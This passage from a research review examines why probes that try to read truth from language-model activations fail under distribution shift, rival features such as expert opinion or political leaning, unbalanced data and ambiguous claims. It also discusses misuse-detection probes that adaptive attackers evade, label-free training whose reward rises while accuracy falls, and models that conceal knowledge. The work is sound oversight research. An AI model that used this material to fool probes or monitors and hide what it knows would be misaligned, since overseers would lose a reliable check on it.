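| *Answer probability, no training* | *0.57* | *−0.01* |

On short answers, the probe beat the model's own probability when its labels came from the same dataset as the test data, but did worse with labels from any other dataset. On Llama, only one of the eleven trained methods beat the model's probability when the test data differed from the training data, and it did so narrowly, in the setting where they differed least. On long answers, neither the probe nor the probability worked well once the data changed.

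Part of this decline comes from the measure of correctness, which was mostly an automatic score of factual consistency. When a language model judged the answers instead, the probe's performance fell less, scoring 0.48 on short answers after training on several tasks and 0.14 on long ones.

Training on several datasets from a different task also gave better results than training on one dataset from the same task. On Gemma-2-9B, the same probe showed this pattern on short answers but the reverse on long ones, and results for other methods also varied. These results only partly support Ying and colleagues' recommendation to train on diverse data. A single easy set of number comparisons is at the opposite extreme from diverse training data.

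Probes trained separately on each dataset still worked, so the activations still contained the information but encoded it differently across datasets. Design choices that made little difference on familiar data, such as using the middle layer instead of the last one, mattered much more on unfamiliar data. A developer who tested only on the easy set could not notice this.

### Probes in use at Google

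Companies already use probes on real traffic to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their accuracy is not evidence that probes can identify true answers, but the paper does show how probes trained on labelled data perform when the inputs change.

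Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. A simple probe scores each token (a word or part of a word) and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful passage of 50 tokens scores 4 per token and harmless text scores −1. In a prompt of 150 tokens that includes the passage, the average is about 0.67, and the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens with the same passage, the average is about −0.98, and the probe misses the passage.

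Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with the highest score in the prompt, using several such scores at once. This keeps the rest of a long document from diluting the score of a short harmful passage, and it improved results on long prompts even though the probe was not trained on any. Broad transfer still required varied training data as well as the new design, and the changes helped little against attackers who adapted their prompts to the probe.

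The best system passed uncertain cases, fewer than 10% of prompts, to a language model. It missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone.

These remedies depended on labelled test sets and a second judge good enough to settle the uncertain cases. A developer whose task people can't check has neither. People can usually recognise a request for an attack, so the researchers could build labelled test sets for long prompts, long conversations and known tricks, and see where each probe failed, which is how they found the problem with long prompts.

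### Signals of correct code

Computer code is closer to the intended use, because a developer may well want to know whether a program is correct without being able to check it. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and judge whether they were correct. The researchers used tests to label the programs as correct or incorrect. They then tried to predict from the models' probabilities and activations whether a program was correct and whether the model had judged it correctly.

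The study trained each predictor on one programming language and tested it on another, or trained it on algorithmic puzzles and tested it on practical tasks that use software libraries. No predictor of the verdict transferred reliably between puzzles and practical tasks. Predictors of program correctness transferred better, but largely because they recognised problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much worse at picking out the correct program among several for the same problem.

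A simple example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 90% of the programs for easy problems are correct and 10% of those for hard problems are, with equal numbers of each. A predictor that recognises only whether a problem is easy would have an AUROC of 0.90 over all the programs together:

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.90$$

For two programs that solve the same problem, it would do no better than chance. Canavan and colleagues avoided this in GSM8K by keeping one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. Tests of transfer that don't pair their examples this way may overstate how well a technique judges individual claims.

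The most promising method trained a probe only on the part of the activations that controls the model's verdict. To find that part, the researchers copied parts of the activations from one example into another and looked for the one that made the verdict change accordingly. For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of the model's own confidence on familiar data, and 0.09 higher when the programming language changed. It was also 0.04 higher on average than that of the best method that did not use such interventions.

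The advantage did not hold consistently for gpt-oss or for transfer between puzzles and practical tasks. Restricting a probe to what the model uses could help with finding truth, because the probe should be less likely to pick up unrelated features. But a model that defers to a professor also uses the professor's opinion, so the method might keep the feature a developer most wants to exclude.

### What larger models change

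A larger model should help when a smaller one has not worked out the answer, as in the three-operation arithmetic. It may also represent truth more distinctly. In the tests by Canavan and colleagues, the easy-to-hard probe did much better on command sequences with the 70-billion-parameter Llama than with the smaller Llama, though this is only one task.

Model size made less difference in two other studies. Hase and colleagues found that easy labels recovered close to the full gap on college questions for Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so the benefit did not change with size. Ying and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and tested them on sycophantic answers, where the AUROC was 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter chat model and 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

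Later training made a bigger difference. In the pretrained versions of the same two models, those probes reached 0.74. Training a model to be an assistant seems to make its activations for sycophantic answers less similar to those for other falsehoods, although in Qwen models this effect appeared only with a different probe setting. This supports Canavan and colleagues' decision to use pretrained models, but 0.74 is still far below the probes' scores above 0.95 on familiar data.

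Aliasing is a property of the labels, so a larger model cannot remove it. A larger model could make aliasing more harmful, since a model that predicts people better may represent their beliefs more clearly. It could also make aliasing less harmful, if truth becomes easier for a probe to find than those beliefs. These experiments cannot establish which effect is stronger. The studies of truth and correct answers tested models of up to about 70 billion parameters, and the experiments on negation and counting tested models of up to 9 billion.

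## Experiments with ensembles and hybrid methods

CCS, PCA and the easy-to-hard probe each find a single direction, and they fail if that direction tracks the wrong feature. Canavan and colleagues tested two remedies. One is to collect many probes without using labels, in the hope that at least one tracks truth even if the most prominent feature is something else. The other is to use both of the developer's datasets, with unsupervised methods finding the prominent features of the hard set and labels from the easy set ruling out those unrelated to truth. Both remedies helped in some cases, but neither worked reliably.

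### Ensembles weighted by consensus

The researchers built their ensembles from two kinds of probe. Random probes are directions drawn at random, without using any data. PCA probes are the directions of greatest variance, starting with the one that an ordinary PCA probe uses. Each ensemble had 128 or 256 probes, and its truth score was a weighted sum of the probes' scores.

A weighted sum of linear probes is itself a linear probe:

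$$\sum_k w_k\,(\theta_k \cdot x) = \Big(\sum_k w_k\,\theta_k\Big)\cdot x$$

An ensemble is another way of choosing a direction, so it can't detect anything that a single probe couldn't. The result depends on the candidates and their weights.

Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time. Each new probe gets a weight of 1 if its labels on the training set match those of the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. Without the negative weights, probes that follow the same feature in opposite directions would cancel out.

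Suppose that five probes judge four political statements. Three of the probes follow political leaning and two follow truth, and one probe of each kind points the wrong way round:

| Probe added | Left, true | Left, false | Right, true | Right, false | Agreement with ensemble | Weight | Ensemble's scores afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | + | + | − | − | – | 1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
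| Politics, reversed | − | − | + | + | 0% | −1 | 2, 2, −2, −2 |
| Truth | + | − | + | − | 50% | −1 | 1, 3, −3, −1 |
| Politics | + | + | − | − | 100% | 1 | 2, 4, −4, −2 |
| Truth, reversed | − | + | − | + | 50% | −1 | 3, 3, −3, −3 |

The political probes either match the ensemble completely or oppose it completely, so the procedure aligns them all. The truth probes agree with the ensemble half of the time whichever way they point, so the procedure cannot align them, and here they cancel exactly. The finished ensemble sorts the statements by party and carries no information about truth. If three probes had followed truth and two had followed politics, the same procedure could have produced a perfect truth probe. Consensus weighting amplifies whatever most of the probes share, whether or not that is truth.

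Random probes are likely to share a feature that accounts for much of the variation in the data, because every random direction picks up some of that feature. PCA probes are less prone to this problem because their scores are uncorrelated on the training set. If one probe's scores correlate strongly with politics, the other probes' scores can correlate with it only weakly. But this also gives consensus weighting little information, since labels from uncorrelated scores tend to agree about half of the time.

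### Ensembles weighted by the easy set

The researchers also tried choosing the weights with the labelled number comparisons. If $a_k$ is the AUROC of probe $k$ on the easy set, its weight is:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{(a_k - 0.5)/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{(a_j - 0.5)/0.1}}$$

This function is called a softmax, and the 0.1 is its temperature. A lower temperature gives more of the weight to the best probes.

Suppose one probe out of 128 has an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy set and the other 127 have an AUROC of 0.5. The good probe contributes $e^4 \approx 54.6$ to the sum and each of the others contributes 1, so it gets 54.6/181.6, or about 30% of the weight. In an ensemble of 256, it would get about 18%. With a temperature of 0.05 instead of 0.1, its share among 128 probes would be about 96%.

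Whether 30% is enough depends on how correlated the other probes' errors are. Suppose the good probe also has an AUROC of 0.9 on the hard set, and all scores are normally distributed with the same spread. If the other 127 probes make unrelated errors, these mostly cancel, and the ensemble's AUROC is still about 0.90. If all 127 track the same rival feature in the same direction, the ensemble's AUROC falls to about 0.69.

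Random probes that share a feature should point in both directions along it, so they should mostly cancel out. However, the easy-to-hard probe's scores on LIAR matched political leaning even though it was trained only on numbers. Directions that do well on number comparisons may therefore lean one way politically, and the weighting would then favour that lean.

The formula also wastes useful candidates. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 usually ranks true claims below false ones, so reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.9, but the softmax gives it almost no weight. Subtracting 0.5 makes no difference, because the constant cancels from the numerator and denominator. Using $a_k - 0.5$ directly as the weight would have given this probe a negative weight, which reverses its ranking and makes it useful. Random and PCA probes have no natural orientation, so unless the researchers oriented them beforehand,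 about half of the good candidates would be lost.

A more basic problem is that easy labels cannot exclude a probe that mixes truth with something else. Imagine activations of two numbers, the first for truth and the second for political leaning. In number comparisons the second is always 0. A probe along (0, 1) scores every comparison the same, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its weight is low, as intended. But a probe along (1, 3) ranks the comparisons perfectly, because only the first number varies there. On political statements it gives these scores:

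| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Left-leaning** | 1 + 3 = 4 | −1 + 3 = 2 |
| **Right-leaning** | 1 − 3 = −2 | −1 − 3 = −4 |

The mixture's verdicts match party in every case, even though it is perfectly accurate on the easy set. Almost all random directions are mixtures of this kind.

### One probe trained on both datasets

The hybrid probe combines the two kinds of training directly. It minimises a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard set and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy set:

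$$L = L_{\text{CCS}}(\text{hard set}) + \lambda\,L_{\text{supervised}}(\text{easy set})$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses. The supervised loss should rule out the arbitrary features that satisfy CCS, and the CCS loss should adapt the probe to the hard task.

The mixed probe shows how this can fail. Its political part has no effect on number comparisons, so it doesn't change the supervised loss, but it can reduce the CCS loss on the hard set. If the model is unsure about the hard claims, the number for truth might be only 0.2 or −0.2 there. A probe that relied on that number alone would give low-confidence verdicts, which the confidence term penalises, whereas adding political leaning makes the verdicts confident.

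### Results under the three conditions

Every method, including the ensembles and the hybrid probe, was less accurate when the maths problems came with a professor's answer. On LIAR, the predictions of factual correctness from every technique except ensembles of PCA probes matched political leaning more closely than truth.

This is a modest achievement, because all the methods performed poorly when tested on facts in LIAR, and a coin toss would also match politics no more closely than truth. Still, it suggests that the ensembles avoided the political direction that the single PCA probe followed. Canavan and colleagues don't explain why, but most of the political variation may lie along a few PCA directions, in which case spreading the weight over 128 or 256 of them would dilute it.

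PCA ensembles did not repeat this success on Civil Comments. Like almost every other technique, they failed to favour explicitness over toxicity when the prompt asked for it. Because the two features overlap, PCA may not have separated them into different directions. Bootstrapped prompting did avoid the rival feature on Civil Comments, but a developer without labels could not have known which technique to use for each dataset.

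The researchers also suspected that a few probes with widely varying scores were dominating the ensembles, so they rescaled every probe to have the same variance on the training set. This made the results worse on the maths problems with the professor's answer. Rescaling should have helped if the only problem was that the professor's opinion had the highest variance. Perhaps the useful information about the maths was also in the high-variance directions. In a PCA ensemble, rescaling gives the 128th direction as much influence as the first, and the later directions may be mostly noise.

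The results on command sequences are the most discouraging for the hybrids. With unbalanced training sets, the hybrid probe did not exceed an AUROC of 0.75, while the plain easy-to-hard probe reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model. Both used the same easy labels, so adding the unlabelled commands lowered the hybrid's AUROC by at least 0.12. This would make sense if normalisation had removed most of the information about truth from the unbalanced set. The CCS loss would still reward confident verdicts, so the probe would have to base them on other features. Ensembles weighted by the easy set also stayed at or below 0.75, so using the labels to weight ready-made probes worked less well than training a probe on them.

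No ensemble or hybrid reached a relative confidence of 60% on the mixture of maths and politics. Ensembles should have an advantage on questions with no definite answer, because opposing scores from different probes should cancel and leave a combined score near the middle. Here, either the probes scored the political claims in the same direction or a few probes dominated the sum. The PCA ensemble weighted by the easy set also ranked the maths solutions poorly.

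### Why the errors don't cancel

Combining predictors works well when they make different mistakes. If three predictors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, and with eleven such predictors it is right 92% of the time. If all eleven make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 70% of the time.

Most real cases lie in between. If the errors of $N$ predictors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is:

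$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the predictors' average is $0.504\sigma^2$ for 128 predictors and $0.502\sigma^2$ for 256. Two independent predictors would achieve $0.5\sigma^2$. Adding more similar probes therefore helps little, because the part of the variance due to correlation does not shrink as $N$ grows. Shared salience creates this kind of correlation. If political leaning is prominent in a model's activations, otherwise different probes may still pick it up, and averaging will remove their individual quirks but not the political signal they share.

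*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) measured the effect with separate language models instead of probes. Its 13 agents were built on five base models and differed in their prompts, in how many answers they sampled and in whether they could retrieve documents. The six agents built on Llama 3.2, the largest group, were only 43 to 49% accurate on 160 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The four built on Qwen2.5 were 76 to 83% accurate.

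A majority vote of all 13 agents got 62.4%. The Dawid–Skene method, which gives more weight to agents that tend to agree with the consensus, got 50.0%. It estimated that the Llama agents were the most reliable because they agreed with one another, and its answers matched their most common answer on 98.8% of the questions. On simulated agents with independent errors, the same method got 99.2% and a majority vote got 97.8%, so the correlation between the real agents probably caused its poor result.

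The obvious correction is to count each group of related agents as about one vote. This raised accuracy to 71.6% on MMLU, but it depended on the largest group being weak. Berti-Equille tested it on hundreds of smaller pools drawn from the 13 agents:

| Largest group in the pool | Effect of discounting on MMLU, against a majority vote |
|---|---|
| Not the most accurate | better in 98% of random pools |
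| The most accurate | worse in 84% of random pools |

Discounting removes the influence of a group whether the group is right or wrong. Two label-free statistics, chosen in advance, barely distinguished the two cases, with AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.51 across all benchmarks. Another version discounted agents that made the same mistakes, but it had to estimate which answers were mistakes. When a wrong group was in the majority, its answers counted as correct, so its members appeared to share no errors.

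The same dilemma applies to probes. A developer could discount the feature that most probes share, which would help on LIAR. But on the standard benchmarks that feature is probably truth, so discounting it would likely make the results worse.

### Choosing one candidate with a few labels

A small number of correct labels can make choosing one agent more accurate than combining the answers of several. With 20 labelled MMLU questions, Berti-Equille could pick a single agent that was 80.5% accurate on average, compared with 71.1% for the discounted vote. The best agent chosen this way also beat every method of combining answers on two of the other three benchmarks.

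These labels came from the same benchmark as the test questions, however, and a developer with a hard task has only easy ones. The agents' accuracies show why easy labels are a poor substitute:

| Agent | SciQ (easy science) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 98.1% | 76.2% |
| Phi-3.5 | 98.1% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.2 with retrieval | 96.9% | 47.2% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 93.1% | 61.3% |

Scores on the easy questions cannot distinguish the top two agents, and they rank the bottom two in the wrong order. A probe's score on number comparisons could mislead in the same way.

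Other researchers have tried to generate better candidate classifiers before choosing one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee and colleagues, 2022) trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled data but make different predictions on unlabelled data from the new task. It then obtains labels for the examples that best reveal which classifier is right, and keeps the classifier with the highest accuracy on them. Labelling random examples is less efficient, because the classifiers agree on many of them.

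Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, developed this idea for cases in which the intended feature and a rival match perfectly in the labelled data, as truth and human belief nearly always do in an easy set. With two classifiers, their method works as follows:

1. Train both classifiers to fit the labelled data.
2. Find the unlabelled examples on which they already disagree most.
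3. Train them to disagree more confidently on those examples, and leave the rest alone.
4. Repeat the last two steps, gradually increasing the number of examples.
5. Use a few labels from the new task to choose between the classifiers.

Unlike weighting ready-made probes, this training separates features that the labels cannot distinguish. It requires an assumption about how often the features disagree on the new task. *Diversify and Disambiguate* did best when the features disagreed on half of the examples, as two unrelated, balanced features would. The method of Daniels and colleagues needs only a minimum rate. With a minimum of 10%, it did best of the methods tested when the true rate was 10%. With a minimum of 50%, it did poorly whenever the true rate was lower. If people were wrong about only 2% of the claims in a hard set, even a 10% minimum would force the classifiers to disagree on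 claims where truth and human belief agree.

Daniels and colleagues ran this comparison on six image and text datasets and used the test labels to match each classifier to a feature. The results therefore show that a good classifier was among the candidates, but not that a developer would have chosen it. The team also reports competitive results on detecting measurement tampering, where a model must tell whether an outcome occurred or something interfered with the sensors that reported it. This task is closer to finding truth in a language model, though they describe it as an early application.

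Choosing from a large pool also takes more labels than choosing among the 13 agents. If 128 probes all guessed at random, about four of them would get five out of five labels right. With 20 labels, the chance that at least one scored 16 or better would still be roughly even. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives an example with image classifiers, where most validation sets contained only two examples of each rare group. Accuracy on these sets was too optimistic, and in one case it led the researchers to choose a version that generalised worse than another they had trained.

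Canavan and colleagues also left out weak-to-strong methods, which train a stronger model on the labels of a weaker one. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) found that a modified version that concentrates on the stronger model's most confident predictions improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 pairs of image models. This version might do less well on LIAR, because a model that had learned to sort statements by party could be most confident about the most partisan ones.

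No one appears to have published results for any of these selection methods on the datasets of Canavan and colleagues. LIAR would be a good place to start, because fact-checkers can supply the few labels needed to distinguish a probe that tracks politics from one that tracks truth. Choosing between two candidates is harder when one tracks truth and the other tracks what people believe. Human annotators would mislabel exactly the examples that could separate the two, so collecting more labels would only make the wrong choice look more certain.

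## What a test of robustness would have to include

Developers cannot measure how well a technique performs on a task that nobody can label correctly. The technique may then give wrong verdicts without the developer noticing, which Canavan and colleagues call a silent failure. Their example is a technique that looks for AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice. Developers could not collect labelled examples of such violations, so a catastrophe might be the first sign that the technique misses them.

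Developers therefore have to judge techniques on other tasks, where someone knows the answers. Such a test is informative only if it includes the problems the technique would face in real use and gives it no help that it would lack there.

### How a failing technique can look successful

A technique's own measure of success can improve while its accuracy falls. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied this in reinforcement learning without correct answers. In one version, the model writes many solutions to a maths problem, and training rewards the solutions that reach the most common answer. If a share $p$ of the solutions reaches that answer, the best response to the reward raises the share to:

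$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With $\beta = 1$, a problem on which the most common answer is wrong might develop like this:

| | Solutions with the most common answer | Solutions with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% |
| After one full update | 64% | 18% |
| After two | 83% | 8% |

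The reward doubles while the model almost stops giving the correct answer. Each step of real training moves the model in the same direction, but only part of the way.

When He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, in this way, it at first did as well on three sets of competition problems as a copy trained on correct answers, but later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps. In a separate experiment with a reward for confidence, they trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time. For only three problems did training change whether the model's main answer was right. For the rest, it made the model more confident in the answer it already favoured.

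Rewarding wrong answers isn't always harmful. In the same study, training on single problems that the model mostly got wrong still led it to solve two other problems. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unclear when label-free training works. A developer who saw only the reward could not tell whether training was still helping.

### Where labels enter a label-free test

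Researchers who test these techniques have the correct labels, and they often use those labels to make choices that a developer would have to make without them.

The clearest case is the sign of a probe, meaning which end of its direction counts as "true". Burns et al. and Canavan et al. both used whichever end gave the better result. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.9 with one sign and 0.1 with the other, the published figure is 0.9, but a developer who guessed the sign would get 0.1 half the time. This biases the results of CCS and PCA upwards.

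This help is a single yes/no choice about which end of the probe means "true", so a few labels could replace it. For a probe that is 80% accurate when read correctly, five labelled examples from the hard task would identify the right end about 94% of the time. Labelled easy examples would also work if the direction kept its meaning on the hard task, but some probes reverse between tasks, as the early-layer probes did on negated statements. Choosing the sign separately for each dataset hides these reversals, because an AUROC of 0.1 then appears as 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this in the experiment with Alice's dislike of companies by setting the sign on texts about other topics and keeping it for the company texts.

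The choice of layer can bias results in either direction. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K, which favours CCS on maths. The same layer may be a poor one for PCA, the easy-to-hard probe or political statements, so some of those failures might have been milder at another layer.

Picking the best layer can also exaggerate how much accuracy a probe loses when researchers add a rival feature. Suppose CCS had a true accuracy of 75% at all 32 layers of the smaller Llama model, and each measurement had a random error of about two points. If the errors were independent, the best layer would appear to be about 79% accurate. On a new version of the data, that layer's measured accuracy would tend to fall back to 75%, which would look like a four-point loss even if the added feature had no effect. The real bias is probably smaller because neighbouring layers usually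 make similar errors. It could matter for the punctuation results, where most accuracies changed by five points or less, but it cannot explain losses of more than ten points.

Using ground-truth labels to choose when to stop a run biases results upwards, because performance can improve and then get worse, as it did for ICM's labels in the failed reproduction and for models in label-free reinforcement learning. A fair test would fix the stopping rule beforehand and report the result it gives, much as Burns and colleagues did when they kept the CCS run with the lowest loss.

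Labels can also enter through the choice of examples. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared ways of choosing which examples to label during otherwise unsupervised training. To keep the comparison fair, every method could choose only among examples on which the model's majority answer was wrong, but a developer would need the correct answers to find those examples. Keeping one correct and one incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem also uses labels, as did the consistency rule that leaked answers in TruthfulQA.

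### The checks that Farquhar and colleagues propose

Farquhar and colleagues suggest two sanity checks for any method that is supposed to find what a model knows. The first is to change the prompt in a way that should not affect the answer, such as adding the word "Banana" or Alice's opinion, and see whether accuracy falls. The second is to compare the method's outputs with the added feature. Without the second check, 50% accuracy in the "Banana" experiment could have meant that the methods had found nothing.

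A method that fails these checks is responding to something other than truth, as the probes seemed to respond to Alice's opinion. The checks may not identify what the method is responding to.

Passing a robustness test shows that the method did not follow one particular feature on one dataset and model. This means little if the model barely represented the feature. Researchers can check this by training a supervised probe to detect the feature. If the probe fails, the feature was too weakly represented for the test to be informative. Canavan and colleagues found that changing the tense of a solution had little effect. A supervised probe for tense would help show whether the techniques were robust to tense or the model barely represented it.

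Passing also doesn't show that a method can handle features that nobody thought to add. Widespread human belief is especially hard to test in this way because researchers can't insert it into half of the prompts as they could a phrase.

A developer could run part of these checks on the real task without any labels. For example, they could change which solution the professor supports and count how many verdicts change. The correct answer is the same in both versions, so if a verdict changes, one of the two must be wrong. If 30% of the verdicts change, the average error rate over the two versions is at least 15%. However, a technique whose verdicts never change could still be wrong about everything. The method also works only for features that can be edited without changing the claim, so it can't be used for the political leaning of a politician's statement.

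### What the February 2026 study can establish

A few realistic counterexamples are enough to show that a technique is unreliable, and Canavan and colleagues supplied several for each of their three conditions. Their study does not estimate how often the techniques would fail on real tasks. Some of its design choices probably made the techniques look worse than they would in practice, while others made them look better.

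The models probably made the techniques look worse. The researchers compared the two Llama models only on the command sequences and used the smaller one for most of the other tests. Both models had to judge each claim immediately, so some wrong judgments may have come from arithmetic they had not worked out.

The study also left out methods that fine-tune the model, including ICM followed by fine-tuning, which had produced some of the best earlier results. It didn't test weak-to-strong methods either. Canavan and colleagues note that these rely on confidence losses similar to those of the unsupervised techniques, so they could have the same trouble with questions that have no answer, but this would need to be tested.

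Mixing maths with politics in the artificial data probably exaggerated how often techniques sort claims by source. A real expert's opinion, unlike the professor's, would usually be informative, so a technique that relied on it would lose less accuracy on average, but its failures would be harder to notice.

Other choices made the test easier than real use. Canavan and colleagues generally studied one condition at a time, although a real security log could be unbalanced, contain prominent irrelevant features and include ambiguous cases all at once. They also did not test models that deliberately interfere with attempts to find out what they know. They list this gap and the untested methods as limitations, and warn that real tasks could present difficulties that their datasets lack.

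### Whether the findings apply to stronger models

As of late 2026, the strongest models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and are far more capable than Llama 3.1. They would make few mistakes on school maths, and a professor's wrong answer would probably not mislead them there, so the specific failures on GSM8K are unlikely to recur.

Other causes of failure, such as the CCS penalty for undecided verdicts and labels on easy questions that match both human belief and the truth, do not depend on the model's ability. Developers would also use these techniques on harder tasks as models improved, and the models could be as uncertain about those as Llama was about the old ones. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple techniques to bring out superhuman knowledge from very powerful models, because some prominent, consistent human beliefs may be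 wrong.

Nobody appears to have published the tests of Canavan and colleagues on a reasoning model of this strength. The closest evidence is indirect:

- Wen and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, for their assistant, but they did not add a rival feature.
- The reinforcement-learning experiments of He and colleagues involved written reasoning and showed a silent decline, but mainly in a model with 1.7 billion parameters.
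- *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) compared prompts that asked Qwen-3-8B and a Gemma model for different amounts of reasoning. On two multiple-choice datasets, reasoning did not reduce the models' accuracy, but probes were generally worst at telling right answers from wrong ones when the model gave a one-sentence explanation. Longer reasoning partly restored their performance.

The last result suggests that a probe's performance without reasoning poorly predicts its performance with reasoning, even in the same model. Written reasoning might help a probe by letting the model work out the answer first. It might also make the probe's output match the conclusion in the text, even when that conclusion is wrong.

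Reasoning models also don't fit the original set-up, which requires a model with no training after pretraining. Developers usually teach reasoning by rewarding answers they can check, such as maths results and working programs. This is itself a form of easy-to-hard generalization, because the labels come from checkable tasks and developers hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't check. A test on a reasoning model would have to separate the technique's effect from the effect of this earlier training. Developers would mostly have to test the strongest models themselves, since outside researchers rarely have access to the activations.

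### Combining the conditions

A technique can pass two tests separately and fail when both conditions are present. The earlier one-dimensional illustration, in which the variance due to truth is $4p(1-p)$ when a share $p$ of the claims is correct, shows how. A PCA probe follows whichever feature varies more:

| | 50% of claims correct | 95% of claims correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak rival, variance 0.10** | truth 1.00: finds truth | truth 0.19: finds truth |
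| **Stronger rival, variance 0.25** | truth 1.00: finds truth | truth 0.19: finds the rival |

Researchers who tried the stronger rival on balanced data and the weak rival on unbalanced data would report two successes, but they would not have tested the stronger rival on unbalanced data. Each of the three conditions can be present or absent, so there are eight combinations to test.

Most studies test much less. Stacey and colleagues surveyed how researchers evaluate probes that predict whether a model's output is reliable, and found that 54% of the papers tested only one kind of change in the data. No two papers used the same combination of datasets. The survey also found that 46% omitted strong unsupervised baselines and 61% omitted strong supervised ones.

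Scores from different conditions need a common scale, because some conditions leave less information to find. The measure that Garg applied to the translation probes can provide one. Its general form is:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the score that simple features of the input allow, and the ceiling is the best score that the whole input allows. In an experiment with small models that combined the results of several simulated studies, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's score was 78% of the way from the floor to the ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the lower score did not mean that the model represented the answer less well. Garg could calculate the ceiling exactly, but for language models a supervised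 probe gives only a rough estimate of it.

Researchers also need to report whether they retrained the probe for each condition. Jayabahu tested 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. When probes were retrained on ally examples for each version and tested on rival examples, their AUROCs for the truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while those of a single fixed probe ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. The model's weights didn't change, so most of the apparent effect of the instructions came from retraining.

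### Conditions and answers that the developers have not seen

If researchers know which rival features a test contains, they can design a technique that handles only those. Some features should therefore stay hidden from them until the technique is final.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, came close to this design. They trained a probe with labels on prompts that asked whether an answer was correct, then changed how the model had to respond, for example by asking whether the answer was incorrect or by making "No" mean correct. They also estimated, without labels, the directions in the activations that such changes affect, and removed them from the probe. When the question asked whether the answer was incorrect, the original probe's AUROC was 0.650 and the corrected probe's was 0.802, close to the 0.805 of a probe trained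 on that version of the question.

The researchers had not used this version of the correctness question to estimate the directions. They also fixed the method and wrote down their predictions before testing another model, Gemma-2-9B, which gave the same pattern. This is stronger evidence than results from a method adjusted until it worked on every dataset. However, they had used negated questions from other tasks to estimate the directions, so negation itself was not new. All the changes were to the form of the response, and the experiments don't show whether the method would resist an expert's wrong opinion.

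The test should also hide the correct answers to the hard examples from a technique's developers. They could use the labelled easy examples and the unlabelled hard ones, as in real use, but they would have to fix the sign, layer, prompt and stopping rule before submitting the technique for someone else to score.

The most useful hard examples would be ones that people get wrong but a machine can check. He et al. point out that a proof assistant can verify a proof in seconds, and that running a program against tests is much easier than writing it. Test designers could ask experts to judge proofs and programs, then compare their judgments with the machine's results. Where the experts were wrong, a technique that tracks truth and one that tracks expert opinion would give opposite answers. These examples would therefore distinguish the two techniques, which easy labels cannot do, but only in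 fields where machines can check the answers.

Training data should have the same proportion of each label as the real task. If 1% of real command sequences are malicious, about 1% of the training sequences should be too. The test set needs extra malicious sequences, because a natural sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten. If a technique caught eight of those ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Researchers could then use the real proportion of malicious sequences to calculate how many false alarms to expect.

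The test should also include models that hide what they know. Researchers can train such a model, as Jayabahu did, but its concealment may not resemble concealment that arises in other ways. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses models, including Chinese ones, that already censor certain topics. Researchers know the facts on those topics, so they can check what a technique recovers. These models may still be easier to test than one that tried to defeat the technique.

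### Worst cases as well as averages

Average accuracy can favour the technique that fails where a developer most needs it. Suppose that an expert has judged 1,000 claims and is right about 900 of them:

| | Number of claims | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert is right | 900 | 98% | 85% |
| Expert is wrong | 100 | 5% | 80% |
| **All claims** | **1,000** | **88.7%** | **84.5%** |

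Technique A has the higher average, but it corrects only five of the expert's 100 mistakes, while technique B corrects 80. Copying the expert would give 90% accuracy, more than either technique, but correct none of the mistakes. If a test reported only the bottom row, a developer would choose technique A or conclude that neither was worth using.

Reporting the worst group beside the average would expose the difference, but the lowest of many results is partly due to chance. If a technique were truly 80% accurate in each of 16 groups of 50 claims, its lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 70%. Researchers should therefore test the worst group again on new examples before concluding that the technique fails there.
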